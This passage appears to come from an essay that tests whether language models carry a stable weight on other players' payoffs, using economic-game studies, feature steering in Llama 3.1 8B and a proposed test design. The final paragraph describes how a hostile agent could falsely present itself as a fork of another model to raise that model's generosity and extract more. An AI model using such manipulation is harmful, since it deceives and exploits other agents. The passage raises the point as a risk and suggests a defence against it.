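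Some of the steadiness may not reflect a preference. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 9B scored below 23 per cent on a test of whether they understood the game. If a model takes at every opportunity without understanding the payoffs, it is acting out of habit, even though a selfish player would make the same choices.

Saponara and colleagues also measured each model's social value orientation, a standard gauge of how someone weighs their own payoff against another's. The scores did not explain how the models played by default, and they depended on how the choices were presented. GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when choosing for itself but prosocial when predicting a participant's choice, and reversing the order of the options lowered the average score across models.

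The models did respond when the prompt supplied an orientation. Saponara and colleagues presented human participants' recorded choices to the models as the models' own, and more prosocial profiles generally led to more passing. On average, this brought the models' play 25 per cent closer to people's in the version that ends with nothing and 36 per cent closer in the other. Like the personas, this shows that models can act on a weight they are given, but they could do this without already having one.

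Results from the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum, are similarly mixed. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the game to eight older models in ten neutral wordings, and varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the amount and the unit. Most models usually split the sum equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from this when the wording, amount or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Some long system prompts written for commercial chatbots made several models more generous.

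Even a consistent equal split is poor evidence of a constant θ. θ permits an equal split only if it is exactly 1, where the agent is indifferent between all splits and even a slight dislike of inequality would make it choose half. That would be consistent with the elicitation results of Abels and colleagues, who found a θ of about 1 and almost no weight on the payoff gap. But a model that had simply learned that half is the proper answer would behave the same way. An experimenter can distinguish the two by changing how much the other side receives for each unit given up. If it receives four, an agent with θ = 1 and little concern for equality should give everything, while one that has learned to give half will still give half.

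### What carries over inside a model

If one internal process influenced a model's choices in several games, those choices would be more than separate habits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for such a process in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They told it to be generous or selfish in the dictator game and compared its internal activity in the two cases using sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into many features, some with a recognisable meaning.

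The model gave away 49 per cent when told to be generous, 22 per cent when told to be selfish and 46 per cent without either instruction. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the values of selected features during a generous run with those from a selfish run. Changing 328 features that are more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing a similar number of features linked to quick associations lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing random features lowered it by 0.6 points.

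They also combined the differences between generous and selfish runs into a single adjustment, which they could apply without mentioning generosity. It also worked in other games. In the trust game, a version of the earlier gift game in which the giver chooses how much to invest, the model invested 16 per cent of its money by default, 43 per cent with the adjustment applied in one direction, and 3 per cent with it applied in the other. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to numerical puzzles with no social element.

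This is good evidence of a shared cause, but the cause looks more like a preference for equal division than like θ. In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment also raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas a higher θ would make refusing less attractive.

The default choices don't fit a constant θ either. An agent that gives away money in the dictator game must have a θ of at least 1. It should then invest everything in the trust game, because investing increases the players' total payoff no matter how much is returned. Llama gave away 46 per cent in the dictator game but invested 16 per cent in the trust game.

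Models may also follow what they take to be normal conduct. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how much 20 models expect receivers in the trust game to return. They showed a model five past exchanges, asked what share the next receiver would return, generated five new exchanges from the answer and repeated this 30 times. The original exchanges gradually stop affecting the answers, leaving what the model assumes without evidence. GPT-4.1's assumptions came closest to the behaviour of human receivers, who return 37 per cent on average.

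Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after seeing one earlier exchange between another pair. They used that exchange, and the model's assumptions about how likely each rate of return was, to predict how much it would return. The predictions correlated with its choices at 0.82, and assumptions taken from human data did almost as well. Even treating every rate of return as equally likely gave a correlation of 0.79, so most of the predictive success came from the exchange. What another pair did should not affect an agent with a constant θ, but it would affect an agent that was trying to do what is usual.

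Training may produce steadier preferences than a prompt does. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of games solved in advance. One version learned to choose as a self-interested player would, and the other as a player that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This second player favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it compares the outcome when both players cooperate with the outcome when both defect, which requires no weight on the other's payoff.

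Lu and colleagues report that both fine-tuned versions were more consistent than the original in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They also tested the models on repeated pricing by two competing firms, which is less similar to the training games. Changing from a prompt that encouraged collusion to one that emphasised competition altered the original model's prices most, the self-interested version's less, and the moral version's least. The self-interested version still charged the competitive price under one prompt and more under the other. Its preferences may not have changed, because a prompt that hints at collusion may lead a selfish firm to expect high prices from its rival, which can make it worthwhile to keep its own prices high.

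### A weight, a belief or a habit

Changes in beliefs can make a stable preference look unstable in other games too. In the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, an agent with θ = 1/2 cooperates if it thinks the other agent will cooperate with a probability above two-thirds. Suppose it estimates this probability at 75 per cent when the other agent is called a "partner" and 55 per cent when it is called an "opponent". It will cooperate under the first wording and defect under the second, even though its θ is the same. An experimenter who looked only at the choices would wrongly conclude that the wording had changed how much the agent cared.

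Letting the model move second removes this problem if there is only one round and nobody else will learn of the choice. Lu and colleagues already ask models what they would do after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. Asking both questions in the two familiar dilemmas would distinguish a weight on the partner's payoff from the most likely habits.

| Second mover | 5, 3, 1, 0: after cooperation | 5, 3, 1, 0: after defection | 4, 3, 2, 0: after cooperation | 4, 3, 2, 0: after defection |
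|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| θ = 1/2 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| θ = 0.9 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Copies its partner | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

An agent with θ = 1/2 reverses its behaviour from one dilemma to the other, although only the payoffs have changed. A habit would be unlikely to produce that reversal. The table also shows that one game can reveal little about an agent, since in the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma an agent that copies its partner behaves the same as one with θ = 1/2 or 0.9.

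A fuller test would begin with choices in which the model can give up 2, 4, 6 or 8 so that another player gets 10. The experimenter would estimate θ from these choices and use it to publish predictions for several other games before running them. The new games would use different wordings, put the model in different roles, and avoid familiar names and payoffs that could prompt a memorised answer. In each game, the experimenter would compare the fixed θ's predictions with those of a θ estimated afresh from that game, and with those of simple rules such as "split equally" and "copy the partner".

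If the fixed θ predicted nearly as well as the fresh estimates and better than the rules, the model would have the kind of stable weight the theory requires. If only the fresh estimates predicted well, the model would respond to payoffs but weigh them differently in each context. If the model's choices stayed the same when the price of helping changed from 2 to 8, the rules would probably predict them best, and their consistency would provide little evidence about θ.

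### If the weight depends on context

The formal results apply even if an agent's weight θ varies between situations, because a threshold such as 2/3 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma applies to the θ the agent has when it chooses. A company that always runs its agents with the same prompt, role and kind of task can measure θ under those conditions and use the theory there. It would have to measure θ again after changing the model or prompt, as the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 suggests.

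Some kinds of context are easy to include in the theory. Agents in Segal and Sobel's model already have a weight that depends on the other side's strategy, and a weight that is higher for copies than for strangers would be just as easy to add. But switching between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" changes neither the payoffs nor the partner, so a theorist can treat sensitivity to that wording only as random variation in θ.

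That variation matters even when the average weight is high enough for cooperation. Suppose A has θ = 1 in half of all contexts and θ = 0 in the other half, and B cannot tell which applies. In the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, B can expect A to cooperate at most half the time, so B needs a θ of at least 0.6 to cooperate and defects if its θ is 1/2. If both agents had a steady θ of 1/2 and knew it, they could sustain mutual cooperation.

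If an agent's weight on others' payoffs depends on wording, other agents can also manipulate it. GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as highly as its own when the prompt described the partner as a fork or as having similar goals, and a hostile agent could describe itself the same way. In the demand game, if A has bound itself to punish a refusal, persuading a selfish B to adopt a θ of 1/2 more than doubles what A can extract. A developer could reduce this risk by having agents ignore unverified claims that other agents make about themselves.
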